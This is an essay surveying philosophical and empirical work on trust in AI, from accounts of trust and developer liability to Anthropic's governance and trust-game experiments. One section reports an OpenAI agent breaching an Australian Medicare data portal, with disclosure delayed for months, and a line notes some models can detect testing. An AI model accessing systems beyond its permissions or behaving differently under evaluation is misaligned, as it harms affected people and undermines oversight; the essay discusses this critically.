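Somebody has to answer the patient's complaint. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) describes trust in medical AI as a relationship between clinicians, AI applications and the practitioners who develop AI, in which clinicians give an application discretionary authority over medical questions. A nurse who skips a round of observations because the model's scores are low has given the model some discretion, while one who glances at the scores but does the round anyway has given it very little.

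Nickel's account of trust involves normative expectations as well as discretion. According to Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, clinicians who trust an application in this sense think that it *ought* to serve its purpose, and they can blame its designers if it doesn't. Durán and Pozzi similarly describe these expectations as being about the AI, but as falling on its designers. The AI therefore doesn't need motives to be trusted, and people remain accountable for what it does.

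It is less clear whether anyone trusts the application itself. Viehoff thinks that, on Nickel's account, people literally do. To avoid committing himself to this, Nickel sketches a "reductive" view in which AI practitioners exercise the discretion and the application is only their means of doing so.

Viehoff objects that if your phone fails and the engineer is the right person to feel betrayed by, you were trusting the engineer, not the phone. One of Nguyen's examples suggests a reply. Climbers have to decide whether to trust a rope after years of falls and bad weather, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't show whether it will hold. Similarly, conscientious developers can produce a model that is bad for dialysis patients. It makes sense to ask separately whether the model will do what it ought to do and whether its makers have behaved well, even if only the makers can deserve blame.

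On Nickel's account, the model failed to serve the purpose for which the nurses gave it authority. He thinks practitioners take on commitments to clinicians by inviting them to trust an application. If the vendor knew its data included few dialysis patients and didn't mention it, it let the nurses down. The patient is not a party to this relationship, and his claim is mainly against the hospital. He entrusted his care to its staff, and the hospital passed some decisions about that care to a model without finding out whether it worked for people like him. This seems right, but it depends partly on what hospitals owe their patients and not only on the account of trust in AI.

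### Keeping to a contract

The computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make the expectations more explicit. They hold that people always trust an AI system with respect to some *contract*, a stated or implied description of what it will do, not necessarily a legal agreement. A user trusts the system if she believes it will keep to the contract and accepts that she will be vulnerable if it doesn't. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep to it. This is close to Hawley's account, but a machine can satisfy the terms of a contract without having agreed to them.

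They add that trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the nurses trust the model because the vendor gave an impressive presentation, and would have trusted a much worse model just as much. Their trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. An inspector could test this condition by showing users better and worse versions of a system and seeing whether their trust changes.

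On this account, the hospital's model may not have failed. The vendor said the model would flag at least 90% of the patients who went on to need intensive care, and it flagged 180 out of 200. The contract allowed for 20 misses, and the man on dialysis was one of them. If the contract had required 90% for dialysis patients as a separate group, it would have allowed only 2 misses among them, and the model would clearly have fallen short.

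The nurses might argue that a model sold for use on ordinary wards comes with an implied promise to work for everyone normally found there. That is plausible, but disputes about implied terms are likely to be as hard to settle as those about Hawley's unspoken commitments. Outsiders can check whether a system keeps to a written contract, which is a great advantage, but somebody has to choose the terms, and the patient had no say in them. If he was wronged, the people who wronged him were those who agreed to an average that could hide what happened to patients like him. A theory that measures systems against their contracts will not reveal this by itself.

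### Values in the design

Zanotti and colleagues do start with such choices. They think calling AI trustworthy, as European policy does, is meant to cover more than how well an algorithm performs. In their view, a trustworthy system must be reliable, but its trustworthiness also depends on the value-laden aspects of its design and use, meaning those that involve a judgment about what matters or who counts. These include whose data the developers use, how much accuracy they give up to make the system easier to understand, and how closely people supervise it.

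Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these systems match or outperform doctors in testing, but some have done significantly worse on dark skin. A developer who tested mostly on pale skin could report excellent accuracy for a system that is risky for other patients.

Zanotti and colleagues distinguish trust in AI from trust in people, but hold that the two share a core. Both are based on reliability, require something ethical in addition, and give a vulnerable person some assurance beyond a good record. If Jessie holds a rickety ladder while a colleague climbs it, the colleague can count on Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. Zanotti and colleagues don't claim that software has moral obligations, but fairness, transparency and human oversight are supposed to provide a similar assurance in an AI system. They do not extend this kind of trust to lifts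 and thermostats, because AI systems work more independently and often more opaquely, and people use them for decisions with much more serious consequences.

On this account, the developers were wrong to collect so little data on dialysis patients, and the hospital was wrong to use the model on those patients without checking the results. If the man on dialysis was wronged, the people who made these decisions wronged him, and they would have treated him unfairly even if he had been lucky enough to get a high score.

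The contrast with reliability is less sharp than Zanotti and colleagues suggest. A model that finds only 60% of the dialysis patients at risk is unreliable for dialysis patients. An engineer could find the same fault by measuring reliability separately for each group, without using the word "fairness", although she would need some view about which groups matter. Transparency and oversight are better examples of something beyond reliability. The comparison with Jessie is also imperfect, because Jessie's obligation gives Jessie a reason to hold on, while fair training data gives the model no reasons. Any assurance comes from the people who chose the data and keep checking the results.

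Zanotti and colleagues consider the worry that calling AI trustworthy lets the people behind AI systems escape responsibility. Critics might prefer to speak of reliance and build ethical requirements into it. Zanotti and colleagues reply that this carries the same risk, since it encourages people to treat moral problems as technical ones for designers to solve. They may be right, but their reply shows only that speaking of reliance is no safer than speaking of trust.

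### Four requirements for a concept of trust

These proposals conflict partly because philosophers want the word "trust" for different purposes. Viehoff therefore treats the dispute as a problem in *conceptual engineering*, the study of which concepts people should use, and not only what they mean by a word now. Viehoff finds four requirements that philosophers on both sides widely accept: a concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain what people do, make sense of their emotions when trust fails, and leave room for distrust.

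An alarm clock is a good test of the distinction between trust and reliance. Nguyen would find it hard to exclude the clock from the things we can trust because its owner doesn't question it. Simion and Kelp would have the same difficulty because it has a function, and so would Jacovi and colleagues because its instructions describe what it will do. Nickel can exclude it because nobody leaves anything to a clock's discretion. Zanotti and colleagues also exclude it, but mainly by reserving their notion of trust for AI.

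Nguyen's distinction, like Ferrario's measure, can count Kant's neighbours as trusting him, as Viehoff points out. Emma Gordon has described the reverse case, in which someone seems to trust a person while still monitoring them. Viehoff nevertheless thinks Nguyen's distinction is as useful as the traditional one, because people need to know which things they can safely stop thinking about. People do need to know this, but knowing who owes them something is a separate need.

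Viehoff finds that no account clearly explains the most. Accounts that require a responsive trustee explain how trusting people can prompt them to cooperate. Nguyen's account explains how people do more by handing parts of their thinking over to other people and things. In the hospital case, it also best explains why the nurse was somewhere else. Simion and Kelp explain why different systems need different features. Zanotti and colleagues explain less, since they take the features largely from existing guidelines and offer no complete list.

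Traditional accounts seem to explain the emotions involved in trust better, since only an agent can betray anyone. Viehoff replies, as Stout did, that not every failure of trust is a betrayal, and concludes that the essential element is surprise, the sudden reversal of an expectation. People can also feel this surprise when a machine fails.

This standard is too low, because Kant's neighbours would also have been surprised if he had stayed in bed. Nickel's account does better here because it gives the patient and the nurses someone they could fittingly be angry with.

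Viehoff's most original argument concerns distrust. Nguyen can define it easily. He trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, which he examines at every step, and neither trusts nor distrusts an ordinary hiking path. But philosophers who reserve trust for people must also reserve distrust for people. On their view, a nurse who said she distrusted the model would be making a category mistake, because she could only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks losing the idea of distrusting technology would be a real loss when large companies sell technology that is hard to understand to people who have little choice about using it. Openly distrusting a product may also press its designers to accept higher standards, which would be a counterpart to therapeutic trust.

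Al and Ryan, however, both worry that talk of trusting AI obscures who is responsible for it. Viehoff cites evidence that people willing to judge AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy are no more likely than others to hold the systems fully responsible. Viehoff also thinks being able to distrust AI probably matters more than the risk of trusting it too readily, but admits this depends on effects that are hard to predict.

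The argument is weaker than it looks, because the nurse can instead say that the model misses dialysis patients and that she distrusts the company that sold it. Both statements are more precise than "I distrust the model", and neither requires a new concept of trust. The shorter sentence is still natural on a busy ward, and correcting her would be pedantic.

Viehoff ends by somewhat preferring moderate accounts such as Nickel's, which allow people to direct normative expectations at machines. Of the five accounts, Nickel's seems to meet the four requirements best. It excludes the alarm clock, explains why clinicians hand over decisions, directs blame at people, and allows the nurse to distrust a model that she thinks will not do what it ought to.

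### Systems that decide who qualifies

Another way to exclude alarm clocks is to limit the kinds of system that can be trustworthy at all. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the only candidates are systems that inform decisions about *qualification problems*, in which someone has to decide whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. "Treatment" includes more than medical treatment, so a system that helps a bank decide who gets a loan would be a candidate. On this view, other systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, however well or badly they work.

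Purves and colleagues want an account of trust that does not require full moral agency but still excludes mere tools. They model it on trust in institutions. A trustworthy system is competent at its task and responsive to the morally important facts about the decisions it informs, and it publicly provides evidence of both.

The hospital's model is clearly a candidate if doctors use it to decide who gets one of the last intensive-care beds. It is probably also a candidate if it only affects whom the nurses watch, since closer observation is a benefit that only some patients get. But the limit excludes many systems that people want to call trustworthy. A self-driving car doesn't decide whether its passengers qualify for anything, and neither does a chatbot that tells someone how much of a medicine to take. A mistake by either could kill, so people who depend on these systems are at least as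 vulnerable as someone applying for a loan.

The demand for public evidence is worth keeping, whatever the concept's limits. The vendor's 90% figure was true, but dialysis patients could learn almost nothing from it about their own risk. They needed the results for their own group, which only the vendor or the hospital could have published.

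## Should trust be placed in developers and institutions instead of AI systems?

Some philosophers generalize from cases like that of the dialysis patients. They think that when people speak of trusting an AI system, they really mean, or ought to mean, trusting the people who build and deploy it. Nickel sketched this reductive view without committing himself to it.

Sutrop (2019), in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that trust should be placed in developers and institutions instead of AI systems. According to *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, she sees trust as two-way communication, in which the trustee expresses competence, goodwill and commitment, and the trustor wants the trustee to prove trustworthy. Reliance on a tool goes only one way. Talk of trusting AI is therefore really about the "individuals and institutions who are responsible for developing,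 deploying and using AI" (quoted in Durán and Pozzi). Sutrop makes an exception for human-like AI, which people could trust directly. That exception mattered little in 2019, but it makes her view harder to apply to conversational agents.

On the strong version of the reductive view, only people and institutions can be trusted, so "I trust this software" is at best shorthand. On the weak version, people can trust software, but in doing so they also trust whoever is behind it. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, objects to the strong version. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee fires it. Since we can only trust something to do what we could rely on it to do, the driver must be trusting the car. A defender of the strong version could answer that the driver trusts Honda's employees to have built the car properly. But the driver could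 be right about the employees and still be wrong about the car, as with the climber's rope.

### Bryson on liability

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a more practical reason for placing trust in people. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she first argues that trust is a relationship between peers, and that AI, as a set of techniques for developing software, is nobody's peer. This argument is weak because infants trust their parents and patients trust their surgeons, though neither pair are peers. Baier also complained that philosophers had paid too much attention to agreements between equals.

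Bryson's second, independent argument is that a company that can describe its system as autonomous or conscious can blame the system for any damage and try to escape liability. Laws deter people because people suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and nobody knows how to build software that suffers in that way. If lawmakers made AI systems legal persons, companies could transfer their obligations to something that no court can punish, which Bryson calls "the ultimate shell company".

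Bryson argues that the complexity of AI systems, which companies may cite as an obstacle, does not prevent anyone from tracing responsibility. She points out that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are much harder to inspect than software. Investigators do this by reading records of who did what and why. She wants developers to keep similar records of their code, their testing and their monitoring after release, and the law to hold them liable unless they can prove due diligence. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. The vendor, for example, could have looked up how few dialysis patients were in the training data, which the man on dialysis had no way to find out.

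Bryson may overestimate the danger of the word "trust". Technology and Society's *AI vs “AI”* mocks developers who say that they built the system, "but then it learned stuff". A company could offer the same excuse for a system it had only ever called reliable. Liability rules protect the injured person, whichever word the advertising uses.

### How engineers stand behind what they build

Drivers trust bridges without knowing who designed them. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes this trust as "linear but indirect". The driver relies directly on the bridge, and engineers "stand behind" it. By presenting themselves as professionals, engineers commit to the standards in their codes of ethics. Hawley's account can explain why drivers may trust the engineers, since it does not require them to have made this commitment to the drivers personally.

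When something collapses, we can tell whom people had trusted by whom they are angry at. The first Quebec Bridge fell in 1907 during construction, killing dozens of workers. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had extended a type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site who could see the structure straining. The disaster damaged confidence in the whole engineering profession. Many newly certified Canadian engineers still pledge to remember their responsibility to society and receive a ring as a reminder.

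After more recent failures, such as Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people also came to distrust companies and government oversight bodies. Nickel attributes this to states taking on more responsibility for technological risks during the twentieth century, and to large companies, auditors and accountancy firms later taking on some of it. Users now depend on many people they cannot identify. Nickel suggests that they may therefore want a particular person to trust, and may settle on a celebrity such as Steve Jobs or Mark Zuckerberg.

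Several parties are involved in a hospital's AI model, including the vendor, the managers who bought it and their regulators, and each can blame another when a patient is harmed. Most people who build AI systems also need no licence, so no professional body can bar them from practising. Taking responsibility for a model helps the patient only if a person or organisation has accepted that responsibility before anything goes wrong.

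### Can anyone trust a company?

Durán and Pozzi expect that philosophers could extend accounts of trust from individuals to institutions, such as the World Health Organization, without much difficulty. Some accounts extend more easily than others. Baier's requires goodwill, which a company's staff may feel towards its users, but staff can leave, and new owners can replace them. Jones's later account requires the trusted party to respond to people's dependence on it, which Al thinks a company can do. It can if its procedures lead it to change a product when users explain what they need. Hawley's account is the easiest to extend, because companies sign contracts and publish policies that still bind them after the employees who wrote them have gone.

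Hawley herself was more cautious, and in a 2017 chapter on groups and organisations she questioned whether the distinction between trust and reliance matters as much for groups as it does for individuals. Perhaps it is enough to say how reliable an organisation is and which of its members people trust. For example, a passenger may expect a railway company's trains to be late but still trust a guard who promises to hold a connecting train.

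This would suit inspectors, who can measure reliability. But an organisation sometimes lets people down even though none of its members has done anything very wrong. Suppose the hospital's managers and clinicians each reasonably assumed that the other group had checked the model on dialysis patients. The patient could not fairly blame any of them very much, but the hospital had undertaken to look after him and failed, so it owes him an apology. Nickel (2011) similarly argues that anger at an institution can be appropriate when nobody knows of any individual at fault. Companies can therefore pass the milder version of the betrayal test.

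Public authorities can also pass this test, since the law gives them duties to the people they serve. But people usually cannot choose a different authority. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, describe how the Dutch tax authorities looked for fraud in childcare benefits with a self-learning algorithm that was biased against ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes. Trusting the tax office instead of the software would not have made parents any safer.

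### Evidence that people can judge

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust, because trusting the untrustworthy is foolish. People place trust well when they give it to the trustworthy and refuse it to others, and for this they need evidence they can judge for themselves. Even if a company publishes a lot of information, it may not help people who cannot understand or check it. *Trust in engineering*, drawing on O'Neill's work with Neil Manson, adds that trust is sometimes reckless without sound reasons. That applies to the hospital, which accepted the vendor's 90% figure on behalf of patients who never saw it.

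In a 2013 talk, O'Neill gave an everyday example of good evidence of trustworthiness. The shop where she buys her socks will take them back without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to her, and she can see that without knowing anything about knitting. An AI vendor could do something similar by promising to compensate patients its model harms, as Coleman's guarantors do.

Under the reductive view, people would place their trust in companies that many of them distrust. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of Americans in which 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts reported little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly. O'Neill's argument implies that nobody should try to increase confidence in the companies before finding out whether they deserve more.

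### Anthropic's promise to itself

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. That mission is to build advanced AI responsibly and in humanity's long-term interest, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a legal body with five seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust is meant to be arranged so that its members have no financial interest in the company.

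In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes who will control the company. The Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The Benefit Trust's power has no expiry date, but its terms can be amended.

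The Benefit Trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. It names four of the seven directors, and the founders' share elects the other three. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that a board committee can reject the Benefit Trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to an employee vote. If the employees side with the founders, the Benefit Trust will have freely chosen only three directors. This is probably why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Benefit Trust.

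Thomas Hobbes observed that people bound only to themselves are not bound, because they can release themselves whenever they like. A company's commitment to its own mission has the same weakness unless someone else must agree to any change. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* discusses earlier terms under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Benefit Trust's powers without its members' consent. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the Benefit Trust was not public. Users have no vote under any of these arrangements.

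The power to amend is not a fault in itself. Baier's friend, who left his sick mother alone to keep a promise, shows the problem with commitments that allow no exceptions. The founders' share may also protect the mission, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. But that protection depends on the founders keeping their current aims. Hawley's suggestion about groups fits this case well, because someone who relies on Anthropic's commitment is in practice trusting seven founders and the four people who currently sit on the Benefit Trust.

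The filing gives outsiders evidence they can partly judge, because it shows who could change the rules. Most companies' internal safeguards provide less evidence of this kind. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and warn that companies can make such changes largely out of public view.

### Three months before anyone told Australia

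In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

The reductive view is right that the complaint belongs with OpenAI, which could apologize and change how it runs its agents. It would be silly to demand an apology from the agent. But the delay shows how much people depend on a company to report its own failures. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, keeping quiet was a failure of honesty, and if it found out only later, not watching its agents closely enough was a failure of competence. Outsiders need to know which it was before deciding what to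 trust the company with in future.

Australians with Medicare records may never have used an OpenAI product or made plans that assumed the company would behave well. If so, on most accounts of trust, they had not trusted it. They were still entitled to expect that it would keep its agents out of their records and admit it if it failed. If developers owed duties only to people who had chosen to trust them, these Australians would have had no grounds for complaint.

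### Who vouches for the certifier?

If a company's word is not enough, someone independent could check it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certification of this kind. Car buyers can look for a certificate that a model could only get by passing safety tests, so they don't have to rely on the dealer's word. Buyers of AI mostly lack such evidence, so they discount every company's claims alike, and a careful company cannot charge more for its care. It also can't easily solve the problem by publishing its systems' weaknesses, because that helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a company that says little avoids both risks.

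A certifier vouches for the system. In Hawley's terms, it commits itself to having checked properly, so it can let users down even if the vendor never lied. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine how a system affects people in use, as well as how the model performs in tests. For the hospital, that would mean finding out whether patients, including those on dialysis, do better on wards that use the model. Certifiers would also have to keep checking, because usage changes and some models can detect testing.

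Certification still requires users to trust the certifier. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis makes this complaint about the European system, in which companies or third parties assess high-risk products and users "will simply have to trust" them. A second body could accredit the certifier and a third could accredit the second, but users would still have to trust a final body that no one else has accredited.

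How much a certificate should raise buyers' trust in an AI system depends partly on how often the certifier passes untrustworthy systems. Suppose 30% of the systems on a market are trustworthy, and a certifier passes 95% of those and 20% of the others. Then 67% of certified systems are trustworthy, so the certificate is worth having. If the certifier passes 60% of the untrustworthy systems instead, the figure falls to 40%. If it passes everything, the figure is 30%, the same as for the whole market, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate. Certifiers have an incentive to be lax when the companies seeking certificates pay them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings were far too high.

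The regress can stop at evidence that people are able to judge for themselves, but adding more certifiers doesn't stop it. A patients' group may not understand how to test a model, but it can find out whether a certifier has ever refused anyone, who pays it, and whether it will compensate patients when a certified system fails. People also don't have to put one checker above the rest or trust any of them completely, because an insurer, a journalist and a rival certifier have different reasons for exposing a bad certificate.

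### When the makers cannot foresee what a system will do

The most serious problem for the reductive view is that developers may not know what their systems will do. Durán and Pozzi raise this problem for systems that learn and adapt, and it is worse for agents that act on their own. Someone could have excellent grounds for thinking that a developer's engineers are honest, careful and skilled, and still have little idea what one of their agents will do. Trust in a good engineer normally carries over to her bridge because she can calculate how much weight it will bear. If she couldn't, confidence in her would not be a reason for confidence in the bridge.

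Defenders of the view can reply that the developers chose to release the system. Cooper may not have known which part of the Quebec Bridge would give way, but he knew that he was going beyond what engineers had tested. Similarly, a man who lets a half-trained dog off its lead can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know whom it would bite. Developers who know they can't predict an agent have a reason to limit what it can reach, or not to release it.

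This is a good reply about responsibility, but it exposes a gap in Bryson's proposal. A developer might follow every available standard, prove due diligence, and still release an agent that harms someone in a way nobody foresaw. Under her rule, the victim would get no compensation. A stricter rule requiring whoever releases an agent to pay for the damage it does would close this gap.

Trusting developers and institutions instead does not restore the user's lost ability to predict what the AI system will do. Bryson wrote in 2018 that after every death caused by a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted. Developers of language-model agents can keep equally full records of what an agent did, but they may be unable to explain why it did it, and the agent's own explanation may not reflect how it produced the action. The nurse therefore needs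 evidence about how the model performs, however much she trusts the vendor.

Trust in developers works best for things they can control. For example, OpenAI may not have been able to promise that none of its agents would ever break into a government portal, but it could have promised to tell the portal's owner within days of discovering a break-in.

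## How do people in fact trust AI systems?

While philosophers debate whether anyone can trust an AI system, psychologists and economists have been asking people how much they trust such systems and observing how people use them. The results can't settle what trust is, but they bear on some claims in the dispute, including the claims that talk of trusting a machine is confused and that a person's betrayal hurts in a way that bad luck doesn't.

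*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, distinguishes three things that researchers call "trust". *Perceived trustworthiness* is a person's impression of whether a system has the qualities that deserve trust. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain. *Trusting behaviour* is what the person does, such as handing over a task or changing an answer on the system's advice. Psychologists usually assume that the impression produces the attitude and the attitude produces the behaviour, but either link can fail. A nurse may think the hospital's model is accurate and still not want to rely on it. She may also follow it without trusting it, because the ward is short of staff.

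Everett and colleagues also separate *performance trust*, trust that a system is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, trust that it is ethical and sincere. One questionnaire measures the two separately, with items such as "skilled" for performance and "has integrity" for morality. A widely used older questionnaire puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on a single scale, so its total doesn't distinguish the two. That makes it a poor test of the philosophical accounts, since Coleman's requires only performance trust and Baier's requires something closer to moral trust.

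People seem to have both kinds of trust in AI systems, one based on performance and the other on morality. In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones. But someone who gives a drone a low moral rating may be judging the army that uses it rather than the drone itself.

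### What people mean by "trust"

In a 2026 preprint, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, Landes, Claessens and Everett tested how natural it sounds to speak of trusting AI. As Everett and colleagues describe the study, participants found "I trust the AI" sensible and natural, but not "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". Hatherley compared trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise, but ordinary speakers apparently hear a difference, so if trusting AI is a category mistake, they don't notice it.

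The moon is an easy comparison, though, because it has no job to do badly. Zanotti and colleagues point out in *Keep Trusting* that people readily say "I trust my scale" or "I rely on my cardiologist", which makes intuitions about trust and AI hard to test. If participants would also say they trust a scale, their answers about AI may show only that it is useful for something. A harder test would ask them which of an AI system, a bathroom scale and a doctor could owe someone an apology.

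The meaning of "trust" also varies between languages. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports that translators render it as *gbekele* in Yoruba, which means dependability, and as *tshepa* in Tswana, which means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. These meanings are close to reliance and normative expectation, which philosophers try to separate, so if a survey is translated into both languages, respondents might be answering two different questions.

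Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries who worked with AI, studied it or had a professional interest in it. The last of 36 questions asked them to describe briefly what trust meant to them, and the answers averaged 16 words. Many respondents used terms familiar from international discussions, such as reliability, but gave them a more communal meaning. They often emphasised relations within a community over individual freedom.

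The paper connects these answers to African relational philosophy. On one such account, the trustor doesn't need to be certain of the trustee's abilities, only to believe that the trustee will act in the trustor's interest and try to meet expectations. The account also holds that trust makes the trustee as vulnerable as the trustor. It gives competence a smaller role than most of the accounts discussed so far, which would explain why Harold went on trusting the father who failed to catch him. The account would also make AI systems poor candidates for trust, since it is hard to see how a user could make one vulnerable. The survey is weak evidence about Africans in general, because 90% of the respondents had degrees and most had links with workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana.

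Much larger surveys often ask about AI in general. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries about whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and found that general optimism about science and technology best predicted a favourable answer. These answers don't measure trust in any particular system, since someone can think that AI is bad for humanity and still trust a navigation app to find the station. A survey of 48,340 people, cited by Everett and colleagues, did ask about particular uses, and respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than in human resources.

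### The price of betrayal

If trust were only a calculation of risk, people should accept the same odds from a stranger as from a lottery. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tests this with a game in which a player can keep $10 or let a stranger decide the outcome. The stranger either splits $30 equally or keeps $22 and gives the player $8. Players stated the lowest chance of meeting a trustworthy stranger at which they would take the risk.

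In Coleman's terms, the player stands to gain $5 or lose $2, so the gamble is worth taking on average if the chance of winning is above 2/7, or about 29%. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) reports that people offered a lottery with the same payoffs wanted at least a 37% chance of winning on average, which suggests ordinary caution about risk. They demanded substantially better odds when the outcome depended on a stranger's choice.

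Bohnet and Zeckhauser also used a "risky dictator game" to test whether players simply dislike a stranger getting $22 while they get $8. In this game, a chance device picks the outcome, but a second person still receives the money. The payoffs to both people are the same as in the trust game, and the only difference is that nobody chooses to exploit the player. People were still more willing to take the risk when chance decided. Bohnet and others made the same comparison in six countries in *Betrayal aversion* (2008).

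Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, might also explain part of the difference. *What you don't know won't hurt you* reports an experiment that varied how players' uncertainty about their partners was resolved, to isolate the effect of betrayal. This experiment too gave evidence that betrayal aversion makes people substantially less willing to trust.

If we count the pain of betrayal as part of the loss in Coleman's formula, we can use these results to estimate that pain in dollars. For instance, if we ignore ordinary caution, someone who demanded a 50% chance in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game would be treating betrayal as an extra loss of $3.

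People also avoid "betrayal" by devices. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied safety products that occasionally cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In one experiment, described in The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), participants chose between two apartments with different smoke alarms. With the first alarm, people in the apartment had a 2% chance of dying in a night-time fire. The second alarm gave better protection overall but carried a very small risk of causing a death itself. Participants tended to give up some protection to avoid that risk. HealthDay's *Emotions May Sidetrack Use of Safety Devices* (2011) describes another of their experiments, which used cars with different air bags.

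An alarm has no motives, so this looks like support for Nguyen's view that objects can betray us. But people may instead be angry with the manufacturer, or they may dislike harm caused by an action more than harm caused by a failure to act. Koehler and Gershoff's *Safety First?* reports five studies of choices between safety products. In the first, people minded the betrayal less when it was an omission, which fits both of these explanations. They also minded it less when choosing for someone else.

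Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, defend this aversion against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It does seem reasonable to be angrier with a company whose alarm starts a fire than with one whose alarm fails to ring. But a family that acts on that anger by choosing a less protective alarm, to avoid one that might start a fire, is more likely to die. Patients might make the same mistake if they turned down a medical AI system because it sometimes caused a death, even though it saved more lives than the alternative.

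### Trust games with machines

If people dislike being betrayed by a person, they may prefer to trust a machine. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that copied human choices with the same probabilities. The machine was therefore just as likely to cost players money, but had no intention of doing so. Players trusted the humans less, even after the researchers allowed for players' beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to unknown odds.

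By contrast, iHLS's *Study: People Cooperate Less When They Know AI Is Involved* reports another experiment, in which more than 3,500 people played games including the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew they were dealing with an AI system, even if a real person would benefit from the outcome. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, adds that people behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was making the decisions.

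The two results may be compatible. Players can use what they know about people to predict a machine that copies human choices, but they have to guess how an AI system will behave. They may also feel less need to be fair when no person is making the decision. If so, there may be no general answer to whether people trust machines more than humans.

Researchers now run trust games with language models too. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), each participant got 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number *x* of them to an AI system. The system received 3*x* and chose how much, *y*, to send back, so the participant ended up with

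100 − *x* + *y*.

Participants gain by sending points if the system returns more than a third of what it receives. But the researchers told them that the system was motivated to maximise its own points. A system that did this in a single round would return nothing, so a participant who took the description literally should send nothing. Those who sent points may have doubted the description, or hoped the system would be generous anyway. The researchers used *x* to measure trust, but it could reflect any of these thoughts.

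Trust games also measure less when the trustee has no use for money, and Everett and colleagues note that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. Returning money is evidence that a human is trustworthy because she could have kept and spent it, but a language model has no such temptation to resist. The amount that players send is also harder to interpret. People may send a stranger money partly out of kindness, because the stranger can enjoy whatever she keeps, but points that a language model keeps benefit nobody. A player who sends less to the model may therefore trust it just as much but have no reason to be generous. Paying the model's share to a real person would deal with the second problem but not the first, since the model would still give up nothing of its own.

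*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) treats delegating a task to an AI agent as a trust game. The user invests money, time or computing power, and the agent can "betray" the user by failing, hallucinating or misleading. This describes the user's risk well but stretches the word "betray". An agent that invents a reference has failed, but philosophers disagree about whether it has betrayed anyone.

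The paper also explores using the language model whose expectations are most like people's as a stand-in for human participants. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* gives some reason for caution. In its 50-round trust game, people invested more in partners who had proved trustworthy, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 favoured partners labelled as human, however those partners behaved. That is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently, but researchers would have to compare them with real people first.

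### Distrusting advice and taking it

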